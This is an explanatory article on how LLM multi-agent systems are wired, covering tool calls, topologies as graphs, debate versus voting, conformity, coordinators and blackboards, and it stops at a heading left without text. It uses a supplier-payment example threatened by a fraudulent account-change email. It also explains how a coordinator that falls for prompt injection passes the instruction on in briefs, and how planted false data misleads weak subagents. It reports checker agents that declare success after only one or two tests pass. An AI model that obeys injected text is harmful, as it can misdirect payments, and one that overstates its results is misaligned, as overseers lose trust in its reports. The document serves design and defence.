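# Communication topologies in LLM multi-agent systems, and which agents can turn messages into actions

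## Agents, messages, tools and the graphs that connect them

A language-model multi-agent system is a group of programs, each using a large language model, that exchange text to complete a task together. The survey *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists software engineering, social simulation and recommendation among their uses. Builders hope that several agents with separate jobs can do what one agent can't. They must decide which agents may message which others, how much each agent sees of the others' work, and which agents can act outside the conversation, for example by paying a bill.

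### The agent loop and the tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. On each turn, the model reads its context (all the text it is given for that turn) and writes either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request that software outside the model carries out. The software adds the result to the context and the model runs again, until it writes a final answer or reaches a limit.

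Researchers divide this loop in different ways, though the choice makes little difference. Yan and colleagues divide an agent into brain, perception and action. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into profile, memory, planning and action. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) is more formal and writes an agent's output as y = m(o, e, x), where m is a model applied to an objective o, an environment e and an input x.

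The tool call deserves a closer look, because it is the only point at which text turns into anything else. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for linking models to tools, contains a small weather example:

1. The client, a connector inside the application that runs the model, asks a server which tools it offers. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects. Here there is one tool, which takes a location.
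2. The model picks the tool and writes the argument "New York".
3. The client sends the call to the server, and the server returns a line of text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
4. The client puts that line into the model's context, and the model carries on from there.

The error from a failed call comes back by the same route. If the model asks for a flight on a past date, the error message enters its context, and it can try again with a later date.

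The model writes the request and the client sends it, so software or a person can refuse the request before it is executed. Whoever builds the application decides whether to include such a check. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person pressing a button. It also says that there should always be a human able to deny a call, but this is only a recommendation, because technical standards use "must" for requirements.

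Some tools, such as a weather lookup, only read information. Others cause an effect, which is a change outside the agents' conversation, such as a payment, a sent email or an altered file. An acting agent holds at least one tool that can cause an effect. Every tool call also runs under some authority, meaning the permission that allows it and the person or system that grants that permission. In Model Context Protocol, the permission can travel as credentials with each request, and a server may list fewer tools for a caller with narrower rights. An agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in order.

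### How one agent's words reach another

In most current systems, one agent's output reaches another by plain copying. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOC*, a paper on how agents pass messages along, write the usual scheme as a formula. Agent j's response is

response_j = f_j(system prompt + task + context_j)

where f_j is the agent's model, the plus sign means joining texts end to end, and context_j is the string of responses from every agent with a link into j, one after another.

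A message from another agent appears in the same stretch of text as the receiving agent's own instructions. The model can tell them apart only by their wording and any labels the software adds, which are also text.

The formula also shows that agents send their responses over the link but not the trajectories that produced them. For example, an agent that receives the sentence "this invoice is due on Friday" doesn't receive the invoice itself.

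### Topology as a graph

A topology is the graph that says which agents can pass information to which others. Each agent is a node. Each arrow, or directed link, runs from an agent that can send to an agent that can receive. Guan and colleagues store the arrows in an adjacency matrix, a square table of zeros and ones with a 1 in row i, column j when information can flow from agent i to agent j. For five agents in a chain, where each passes its output to the next, the matrix is:

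```
            to 1   2   3   4   5
from 1         0   1   0   0   0
from 2         0   0   1   0   0
from 3         0   0   0   1   0
from 4         0   0   0   0   1
from 5         0   0   0   0   0
```

The number of links is the number of ones, which here is 4. In a star, one agent in the middle exchanges messages with each of the other four, which takes four links out and four back, or 8 in total. In an all-to-all graph, each of the five agents can send to the four others, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 links.

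Powers of the matrix count indirect routes. The entry in row i, column j of the kth power is the number of k-step routes from agent i to agent j. For the chain, the only nonzero entry in the fourth power is a 1, for the route from agent 1 to agent 5, and agent 5 has no route to any other agent.

A blackboard is a shared store that agents read and write instead of addressing one another. In the graph, it is a sixth node alongside the five agents. Each agent has one link to the board for writing and one from it for reading, which makes 10 links in all. No two agents are linked directly, but squaring the matrix gives exactly one two-step route from each agent to every other, a write followed by a read. All 20 sender-receiver pairs are therefore open, as in the all-to-all graph, with half as many links.

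| Structure | Links, 5 agents | Links, n agents | Sender-receiver pairs with a route (of 20) | Longest shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | n − 1 | 10 | 4 steps |
| Star | 8 | 2(n − 1) | 20 | 2 steps |
| All-to-all | 20 | n(n − 1) | 20 | 1 step |
| Blackboard | 10 | 2n | 20 | 2 steps, through the board |

The difference in links between direct messaging and a shared board grows quickly as agents are added. Fifty agents need 2,450 links if each writes directly to every other, and 100 if they share a board.

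A route between two agents doesn't guarantee that a message arrives intact. In a star, messages between outer agents go through the model in the middle, and Guan and colleagues point out that agents along a route paraphrase and summarise, so omissions and slants build up with each step. Agents reading from a board can get the text as its author wrote it. The graph also doesn't show when messages are sent. Guan and colleagues have each agent speak once per round, in an order that follows the arrows. This rules out loops within a round, so a question and its answer take at least two rounds.

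### Telling, directing and acting

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. A Reader opens emails from suppliers. A Planner prepares payments from what the Reader passes on. A Reviewer approves or rejects the payments. A Payer holds the payment tool, which needs a payee, an account number and an amount. An email then arrives asking the company to send a supplier's future payments to a new account. The request may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may be an attempt to steal the next payment.

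Most people would draw this system as four boxes in a row with arrows between them. The arrows could be answers to any of these questions:

- **Who can tell whom?** This is the topology proper. The row of boxes has three links, and a fourth if the Reviewer can send a faulty payment back to the Planner.
- **Who directs whom?** The Planner's message to the Reviewer could be an order, a request or a plain report. The Reviewer can turn down the Planner's work without being in charge of the Planner.
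- **Who can cause an effect?** Assuming that the others have only tools for reading, the Payer alone can. The Reviewer's approval, however much the company relies on it, is a message.

Systems with the same links can differ in who directs whom. In the star, if the middle agent assigns work to the others, as subagents, and collects their results, the topology is hierarchical and the middle agent is a coordinator. Yan and colleagues also describe systems in which all the agents speak at once and a summariser then sends everyone a digest of the round. With a single summariser in the middle, the system has the same eight links, but the summariser may direct nobody. If the agents otherwise exchange messages as equals and none directs the rest, the system is flat in terms of authority, even though its graph is a star.

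Effects are even easier to overlook, because tools don't appear in the adjacency matrix. Guan and colleagues record them inside each agent's node, in a list of plug-ins. If the company moved the payment tool from the Payer to the Reader, the matrix would stay the same, even though the agent that reads strangers' emails could now also send money.

The person who wrote the email also has no node in the graph, but their words enter the Reader's context, and the links between agents can carry those words to other agents.

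An effect can also serve as a message. If one agent alters a file that another later opens, information has passed between them, even if the diagram shows no arrow connecting them. Yan and colleagues class this as implicit communication, through signals in the environment. A full graph of which agents can pass information to which others would have to include every shared file, inbox and calendar, and few published diagrams try to do this.

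### Two protocols, one for acting and one for telling

Two open standards roughly follow this division. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), used in the weather example, links an agent to its tools. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' release post for the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) links an agent to other agents. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents it as a way for agents to collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context.

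Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, explain the difference between MCP and A2A with a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's manager agent reads the stock list through MCP, then contacts suppliers' agents through A2A. Each supplier's agent publishes a card that lists its skills and security requirements. An order becomes a task with its own identifier, and the supplier's agent can update the task, pause it or offer a substitute ingredient. The manager agent never sees how the supplier's agent does its work. For the purchase itself, Jones and Blount add two more protocols, one to structure the checkout and one to carry verifiable proof that somebody authorised the payment, so in their design a message requesting a purchase is separate from the permission to pay for it.

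The distinction between MCP and A2A only roughly matches the distinction between passing on information and acting. An MCP call may only fetch information, as the stock list shows. An A2A message may lead to a delivery, which the supplier's side then carries out through some tool. Jones and Blount also allow that a simple skill of a remote agent could appear to the caller as an MCP tool. A designer therefore has to find out which tools each route leads to.

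An MCP tool call carries the tool's name, its arguments and some metadata about the client software. It has no required field for recording which email or colleague's message led the model to make the call. Builders have to add this provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and who passed it on.

### How the surveys sort these systems

Yan and colleagues sort systems into five architectures. Flat and hierarchical have roughly the meanings given above. In a team architecture, agents form specialist groups. In a society, they follow norms and conventions, as in simulated towns. Hybrids combine these architectures. Yan and colleagues also distinguish three paradigms of communication: message passing, in which agents send text to one recipient or to all; the speech act, an utterance meant to instruct, request or persuade; and the blackboard. The paradigms can overlap, since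 an order is also a message, and the survey's overview lists several systems under both message passing and speech act.

Tran and colleagues say there are four classes of communication structure but list only three: centralized (the star), decentralized, and hierarchical (agents in layers). They have no class for blackboards and instead count a shared database or messaging interface as part of the agents' environment. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, treat the shared message pool as its own topology, alongside chain, decentralized, hierarchical, and centralized.

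The schemes collide over particular systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev are two well-known programs in which agents play the staff of a software firm, and here is where each survey files them:

| System | Yan and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Team, with a blackboard | Decentralized | Centralized |
| ChatDev | Hierarchical | Decentralized in the text, hierarchical in the summary table | Chain |

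Guan and colleagues, for their part, cite MetaGPT as an example of a chain.

Some of this disagreement is probably carelessness, but most of it seems to come from classifying systems by different criteria. MetaGPT has specialised roles, an assembly line that runs from one role to the next, and a shared message store. Someone could call it a team based on its division of labour, a chain based on its order of work, or a blackboard based on where its messages go. A claim that "hierarchical systems do better" therefore means little without knowing which definition of hierarchy it uses.

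None of the three surveys sorts systems by which agents can cause an effect. Chen and colleagues come closest when they describe teams whose members have different tools, in which agents send their messages to whichever colleague can perform the action. In the four-agent company, that colleague is the Payer.

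## The case for exchange between equals

Advocates of flat topologies, where no agent is in charge, argue that agents are more likely to catch one another's mistakes if they have all tried the same problem and can read the working behind each answer. A coordinator that misreads the question can give all its subagents the wrong task, whereas an equal that misreads it produces only one of several answers.

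Researchers have tested this idea mostly through multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They compared it to solving an exam question in two ways, or checking a biography against several sources. In AI safety, "debate" can also refer to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in which agents argue and a person judges. Du and colleagues' version has no judge or assigned sides.

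### A debate, step by step

1. Each agent receives the same question and answers it alone.
2. Software copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the other agents' contexts.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, using the others' solutions as additional information.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree, software counts their final answers and returns the most common one.

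Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the revision step as

y(i, t) = D(x; R(i, t))

where y(i, t) is agent i's answer in round t, x is the question, D is one round of debate, and R(i, t) is the set of previous-round answers that agent i can see. The topology affects only R. In an all-to-all debate, R contains everyone's answers, including the agent's own.

Suppose three agents check a bill for 40 chairs at $50 each, with 10% off the chairs and $100 for delivery. Agent C gets the right total, $1,900, but agents A and B also take 10% off the delivery and get $1,890. An immediate vote would return $1,890 by two to one.

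If the debate goes well, A and B read C's working, notice that the discount covers only the chairs, and change their answers. All three then vote for $1,900.

If the debate goes badly, C sees two matching answers, decides it misread the discount, and switches. All three then vote for $1,890. The wrong total would have won without a debate too, but the debate has removed the two-to-one split, which was the only sign that somebody should check the bill.

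A debate can also reach an answer that no agent started with, which a vote over their first answers cannot do. Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, a question about a 200 GB download that has to restart from the beginning after a 20-minute interruption. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's reasoning, ChatGPT gave the right answer, 160 minutes.

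### Debate against repeated sampling

Du and colleagues got their main results by having three copies of GPT-3.5 debate for two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, debate scored 81.8%, against 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a majority vote. On 100 grade-school maths problems, the scores were 85%, 77% and 81%. However, the vote used one answer from each agent, while each debater wrote at least two and read the others' work, so some of the gain could have come from the extra computation.

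A fairer comparison is with self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times independently, with some randomness, and software takes the most common answer. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate protocols with self-consistency and other methods on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. Debate didn't reliably outperform the other methods, and its results depended heavily on settings. In one protocol, a "devil" agent argues against the first agent's answer. Adjusting how often the devil should agree raised accuracy by about 15% on medical licensing questions. More disagreement worked better on deliberately counter-intuitive arithmetic puzzles, so a designer would need to know the kind of question in advance.

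Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven benchmarks. With one 7-billion-parameter model, a vote over the agents' first answers averaged about 77%. All-to-all debate used more computation but averaged about 74% after two rounds and 71% after five. Much of that gap came from one arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. The two-round debate scored slightly higher than the vote on four of the other six benchmarks.

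The most thorough comparison is by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, who tested 23 open-weight models. They matched three agents debating for three rounds, which makes nine answers, with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. These are the average scores on the three short-answer tasks where the models had room to improve:

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
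|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

At an equal number of answers, then, debate still beats a single agent but no longer beats a vote. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), because agents have to read one another's work. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level.

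Some papers do find an advantage for debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), debate scored 87.91% and voting 86.69% at inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state, with ten GPT-4o calls for each method. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also finds a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses that mostly cancel out. Debate might be worth the computation it uses if someone could predict the wins. *iMAD* (2025) proposes starting a debate only when one agent's first response suggests that it would help.

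Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because debate can improve little when a frontier model already answers nearly every question correctly. The questions are also short and self-contained, unlike the longer tasks in Kim and colleagues' controlled comparison of structures.

### Why voting is hard to beat

Voting works well when agents make different mistakes. If each agent has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%. But the errors of copies of one model often aren't independent. If the copies all misread a question the same way, extra votes repeat the error, and a debate has no dissenter for the others to learn from.

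To explain why debate might add so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent's belief as something like a bag of counters. Suppose an agent starts with six counters for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, its own and four peers', and adds a counter for each. If the peers have the same odds, three of the five answers are right on average. The bag then holds, on average, nine right counters out of 15, and the probability is still 0.6. This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one. Individual agents may move towards the truth or away from it, but their average probability of answering correctly stays the same.

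The argument depends on agents counting answers without weighing the reasons behind them. Advocates of debate believe that good reasoning persuades more than bad, and there's some evidence for this. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. So debate pushed agents towards the truth, but more independent answers helped the final result at least as much.

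Choi and colleagues also tried to bias the process toward correct answers. When they prevented correct answers from being changed, average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%, but this method requires already knowing the answers. A practical version, in which agents sometimes adopt the previous round's majority answer, reached about 76%, just below the plain vote.

### Conformity

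In Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951, people went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer on about 32% of critical trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tests models in a similar situation, with seven peers who all give the same wrong answer, and finds that the peers' identity affects how readily a model conforms.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams built from copies of one 7- or 8-billion-parameter model. Agents adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time, and their peers' reasoning led them to abandon up to 70% of previously correct answers. Debate used two to three times as many tokens as having each agent review its own work alone, with equal or lower accuracy.

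*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activations of agents that had joined a majority and found that they still represented the premise of their original answer. A unanimous result can therefore overstate how far the agents agree. Conformity also depends on what the software puts in an agent's context. Hiding one small model's earlier answer from it raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%, so a designer could reduce conformity by keeping each agent's own answer in its context.

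Du and colleagues had already noticed that their agents were "agreeable", and that prompts encouraging stubbornness led to longer debates and better answers. But stubborn agents also hold on to wrong answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that existing protocols can't distinguish a debate that exposes an error from one that suppresses a correct minority.

Another reply is to mix models, so that the agents tend to make different mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of one model. However, a vote over independent answers from the same mix of models beat debate by about one percentage point, so the results support mixing models more than they support debate.

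Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame debate's failures on the goals that designers set. Agents make misleading arguments when told to win and drop useful objections when told to agree. The paper instead asks agents to send one another truthful, informative messages. With pairs of different models, this approach beat earlier debate protocols at tasks such as finding errors, though beating those protocols is easier than beating a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

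### Fewer links

Cost grows quickly in an all-to-all debate. With n agents and r rounds, counting the first, agents read n(n − 1)(r − 1) messages in total. If the agents sit in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, the number is 2n(r − 1). For three rounds:

| Agents | Messages read, all-to-all | Messages read, ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 60 | 24 |
| 12 | 264 | 48 |

The text grows even faster if the software keeps earlier rounds in each agent's context. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, some transcripts overflowed the context window, the maximum text a model can take in at once, and agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate seemed to trail voting by 1.84 points, but the gap was only 0.06 points after reruns with a larger window.

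Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, measured what happens when agents have fewer links. They define density as

D = 2E / (n(n − 1))

where E is the number of two-way links among n agents. Six fully connected agents have 15 links and a density of 1, while a ring has six links and a density of 2/5. On algebra problems, GPT-3.5 scored 64% with all links and 66% in the ring, with 41.5% fewer input tokens. On grade-school maths, both scored 84.5%, and the saving was 43.6%. Each test had only 100 questions, so a two-point difference means little, but the savings are large.

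A ring slows the spread of both mistakes and corrections. In a ring of six, an agent's answer takes three exchanges to influence the agent opposite. This gives agents longer to work independently, but if most of the benefit comes from the first exchange, a short debate may end before a good argument reaches everyone.

Elaborate link patterns may not be necessary. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) assigns each agent a few distinct peers at random. This method scored higher on average than a ring while using a similar number of tokens, and stopping debates early made it even more efficient.

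### Several routes for the same evidence

Cutting links removes extra routes that can protect a message. In a chain of five agents, everything agent 5 receives from agent 1 has passed through three others, and agent 5 has no other version to compare it with. If agent 1 also sends the message to agent 5 directly, agent 5 can detect differences between the two versions. Suppose that each of three routes garbles a message 10% of the time, independently. Then at least two of them garble the same message only 2.8% of the time.

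The routes must be independent, though. In the company that pays suppliers, suppose the Reader copies an account number wrongly and sends it to both the Planner and the Reviewer, and the Planner then forwards it to the Reviewer. The Reviewer now has two matching messages that come from the same misreading. Looking up the supplier's existing record would give the Reviewer a second source.

This may be a better argument for exchange between equals than the quiz results. In most of those tests, every agent has the same question and no private information, so little is lost if the agents vote without talking to each other. But if only one agent has read a document, the others can't learn its contents from a vote. Ferreira and colleagues note that in earlier research on overseeing AI systems, debate helped most clearly when participants held different information. Tests that deliberately corrupt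 messages can measure the protection more directly.

### Who ends the debate

In a team without a leader, no agent has the job of ending the discussion. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, warns that flat teams can deadlock without a way to break ties. Almost all the systems in his review stop after a fixed number of rounds. Ferreira and colleagues' software breaks ties by taking whichever answer came first. Rules like these are adequate for a quiz, but a two-two split over whether to pay a supplier probably needs a person to resolve it. If every peer has the payment tool, one of them could also pay before the discussion ends.

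Some protocols add a judge, an agent that can end the debate and choose the answer. This removes the deadlock, but the agents are no longer all equals.

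## The case for a coordinator

Three agents can each check a whole furniture bill, but a large research question involves more material than any one of them can read. If they all try, they will mostly read the same pages. Supporters of a hierarchical topology therefore want one agent, the coordinator, to divide the task, brief the subagents and check their results.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls the coordinator a principal, a term from economics for someone who delegates work to others and depends on their reports.

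### One cycle of delegation

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind the Research feature of Claude, the company's chatbot. The feature answers long questions by searching the web and the user's own files. The coordinator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, works in a cycle:

1. The lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan to a separate memory. The software truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens, so the plan could otherwise disappear partway through.
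2. It writes a brief for each subagent, usually starting three to five of them at once.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context, judges the results and searches again. It doesn't see what the other subagents are doing.
4. Each subagent condenses its findings and returns them to the lead agent.
5. The lead agent combines the findings and looks for gaps.
6. If it finds any, it starts more subagents or changes its strategy. If not, it stops, and a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to passages in the sources.

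The main advantage of a coordinator is that each subagent works in its own context. A subagent can read dozens of pages and send back a paragraph, which leaves the lead agent room in its context to think about the whole question.

On an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become about 76. Anthropic doesn't publish the scores or the questions. The team did best on questions that split into many independent searches, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent ran these searches one at a time and failed.

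The team also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, as with the early debate results. Supporters can reply that a single agent couldn't have used those tokens as effectively, because its context would have filled up.

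Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and they come from 2025 models. It also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did, so the advantage of a team could shrink or grow with each new model.

### The brief

Early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The lead agent also gave subagents briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent took this to mean the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

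Anthropic fixed much of this by changing the lead agent's instructions. Each brief now needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A better brief for the chip question might ask for a 300-word summary of what caused the 2021 shortage, based on company reports, and mention that another subagent is covering 2025. The instructions also say to use one agent with 3–10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10–15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

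However, a detailed brief gives the coordinator more chances to be wrong. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested four models on lists of facts to look up, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent did all the searching. In another, a coordinator without a search tool had to delegate each item to a subagent running the same model. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both setups averaged 77%. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating team 66%. Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, the team did worse in 21 and better in 10.

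The coordinators often added guesses to their briefs. When a user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of a song with that title. The subagent correctly answered 2015. When GPT-5 told a subagent what kind of work a new book was, it was right only about 5% of the time. A single agent can make the same bad guess, but it also sees the search results that contradict the guess.

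The coordinator also saw only a subagent's final answer, so it might not learn that a source was blocked. When a website refused access, the team got 54% of the affected items right, compared with 73% for single agents. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little. Builders disagree about whether a coordinator should receive a subagent's full trajectory instead of a summary.

These lists were short and probably came nowhere near filling a single agent's context. The results therefore count more against delegating by default than against Anthropic's use of delegation for very large searches.

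### Sending work back

Many frameworks let the coordinator reject a subagent's work and order a revision. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested this power in isolation in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. For each of 43 laptops, two teams wrote a business report from the product's specifications and customer reviews. Both teams had the same roles, models and tools, and all their agents worked from a shared blackboard. The manager could order up to two revisions per report in one team but could only comment in the other.

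Giving the manager the power to order revisions increased token use by 51.5% and didn't improve the reports. A panel of five models rated the reports slightly less useful with this power, at 4.62 out of 5, than without it, at 4.72. The first drafts were similar in both teams. When the manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept most of its draft and added words such as "may" and "could". Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports had no clear preference between the teams, so the drop in quality is less certain than the increase in token use.

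Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should order revisions only for problems it can verify, such as a missing section or a claim that fails a check. The product specifications were easy to verify, but both teams already copied them almost perfectly, so the manager had almost nothing to correct. Coordinators can also waste effort by repeating work that was already correct. In tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, they immediately delegated the same task again after 6–9% of correct answers.

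### When several agents are worth the cost

By January 2026, Anthropic was advising many customers not to build such teams. In Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, the company reports that some customers spent months on elaborate designs, then got equivalent results by writing better instructions for a single agent. It puts the cost of several agents at 3–10 times the tokens of one agent on the same task, and recommends them in three situations:

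- A subtask would fill the main agent's context with irrelevant text. A support agent diagnosing a fault doesn't need 2,000 tokens of order history, and a subagent can read the history and return the 50–100 tokens that matter.
- The task splits into independent searches. The benefit here is thoroughness, since the team often takes longer overall than a single agent would.
- One agent would need too many tools or conflicting instructions. Agents with 20 or more tools often struggle to pick the right one.

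Anthropic also advises builders to divide work by the information it requires, not by the type of work. Separate agents can research Asian and European markets, but writing and testing the same piece of software doesn't split well because the tester needs to know why the writer made each choice. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic's follow-up post, *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, recommends starting with the simplest design that could work.

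The company that pays its suppliers uses separate agents to read, plan, review and pay, a division this advice discourages. Apart from efficiency, the company may want separate agents so that the one reading strangers' emails has no access to the payment tool.

### Deeper trees

As a team grows, the coordinator's context fills up with reports. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Orchestration*, suggest a single coordinator for roughly three to seven agents and a tree with several levels of managers for systems of more than 10–15 agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes authority and context flowing down such a tree from the top agent through sub-managers to workers, and results flowing back up.

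Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an experiment at Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, in which hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code for one project. The team initially thought planning ahead would be too rigid. But according to a post with the same title by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it ended up with planners and sub-planners that created tasks for workers, and a judge agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

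Trees save space in the top agent's context by discarding detail. Suppose 25 workers each write a 1,000-token report. A single coordinator would have to read all 25,000 tokens. If five sub-managers each condense five reports into 1,000 tokens, the top agent reads only 5,000, but each worker's findings are reduced from 1,000 tokens to about 200.

Caveats are easy to cut when summarizing. A worker might report that a supplier has changed banks, according to an email from an address nobody at the company has seen before. After one more summary, only the bank change might remain.

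*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how losses accumulate. If each handover loses a share ε of the user's original intent, the share lost after k handovers is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

If each handover loses 3% of the remaining information, 14.1% is gone after five handovers and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a later agent recovers lost information by going back to the original request. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a more pessimistic assumption, also unmeasured, that small errors grow as each agent builds on the previous agent's text.

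Summaries are riskier when a weak model writes them. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tests a strong coordinator that has a subagent read a store containing planted false information. The coordinator made errors with a weaker subagent that it avoided when it read the store itself, and the effect grew as the subagent got weaker. When the subagent was as strong as the coordinator, the error rate was the same as for the strong model alone. Delegation caused none of these errors when the store contained no false information. Pairing a strong lead agent with cheaper subagents, as Anthropic did in 2025, may therefore carry a risk that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

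### Assigning work by bid

A hierarchy doesn't need a permanent leader. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a scheme for networks of computers in which any machine could become a manager by announcing a task. In his example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic:

1. Machine 25 needs signal data from one area. It broadcasts the task, the conditions for bidding (having a sensor and being in the area), the information that a bid must contain, and a deadline.
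2. Machine 42 bids, giving its position and listing three sensors.
3. Machine 25 awards it a contract that names two of those sensors.

A contractor can become a manager itself by splitting its task and announcing the parts, so the tree of managers and contractors grows as the work proceeds. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the task again.

Bidding uses each machine's information about its own equipment and whether it is busy, which a manager may lack. Anthropic's lead agent needs bids less because it creates new subagents, which have no other work. Bids make more sense among existing agents with different tools. A2A agents list their skills on cards, which serve a similar purpose. Smith thought his protocol best suited problems that break into fairly independent parts, and Anthropic found its team of research agents most useful for the same kind of problem.

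### When the coordinator fails

A coordinator can slow down the whole system. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so one slow search delays the entire run, and the lead agent can't redirect a subagent that has gone off course. Zhu and colleagues call a sole coordinator a single point of failure, because the work stops if the coordinator fails.

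A mistaken plan does more damage under a coordinator, and the error can be hard to spot. Suppose a coordinator asks five subagents to each get a price for 40 chairs from a different supplier, but doesn't mention delivery. All five quotes leave it out, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

The same is true if the coordinator falls for a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. The coordinator can then pass the instruction to subagents in what looks like an ordinary brief. By contrast, a subagent's mistake reaches the other subagents only if the coordinator repeats it. Researchers have tried to measure this advantage.

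One remedy is a separate checker. Anthropic reports that this works well across many kinds of task, because a checker needs only the finished work and the criteria for judging it. The checker's most common serious failure is to declare success after one or two tests pass, so Anthropic tells builders to explicitly require the full set of tests. The criteria should come from the user's original request, because a checker that works from the coordinator's plan would approve all five chair quotes.

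Builders can also let some subagents talk to one another. In *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, Schmid (2026) says such designs are becoming more practical because models have improved at planning and using tools. In such a system, a subagent that noticed the missing delivery charge could warn the other four directly. But the coordinator would no longer see every message, which would make the system harder to audit.

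Loss of detail is easier to fix. Anthropic recommends that subagents save long outputs, such as code or reports, as files and send the coordinator only a reference. This helps only if other agents open the files instead of relying on a summary of a summary. If all the agents can read from and write to the same store, the system has a blackboard as well as a coordinator.

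## The case for a blackboard that all agents read and write

A subagent that notices a missing delivery charge can post one note on the blackboard for the coordinator and all the other subagents to read, including any that join the task later. Supporters of this design, which is decades older than language models, think it suits problems where nobody can tell at the start which findings will matter, or to which agents.

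### Hearsay-II

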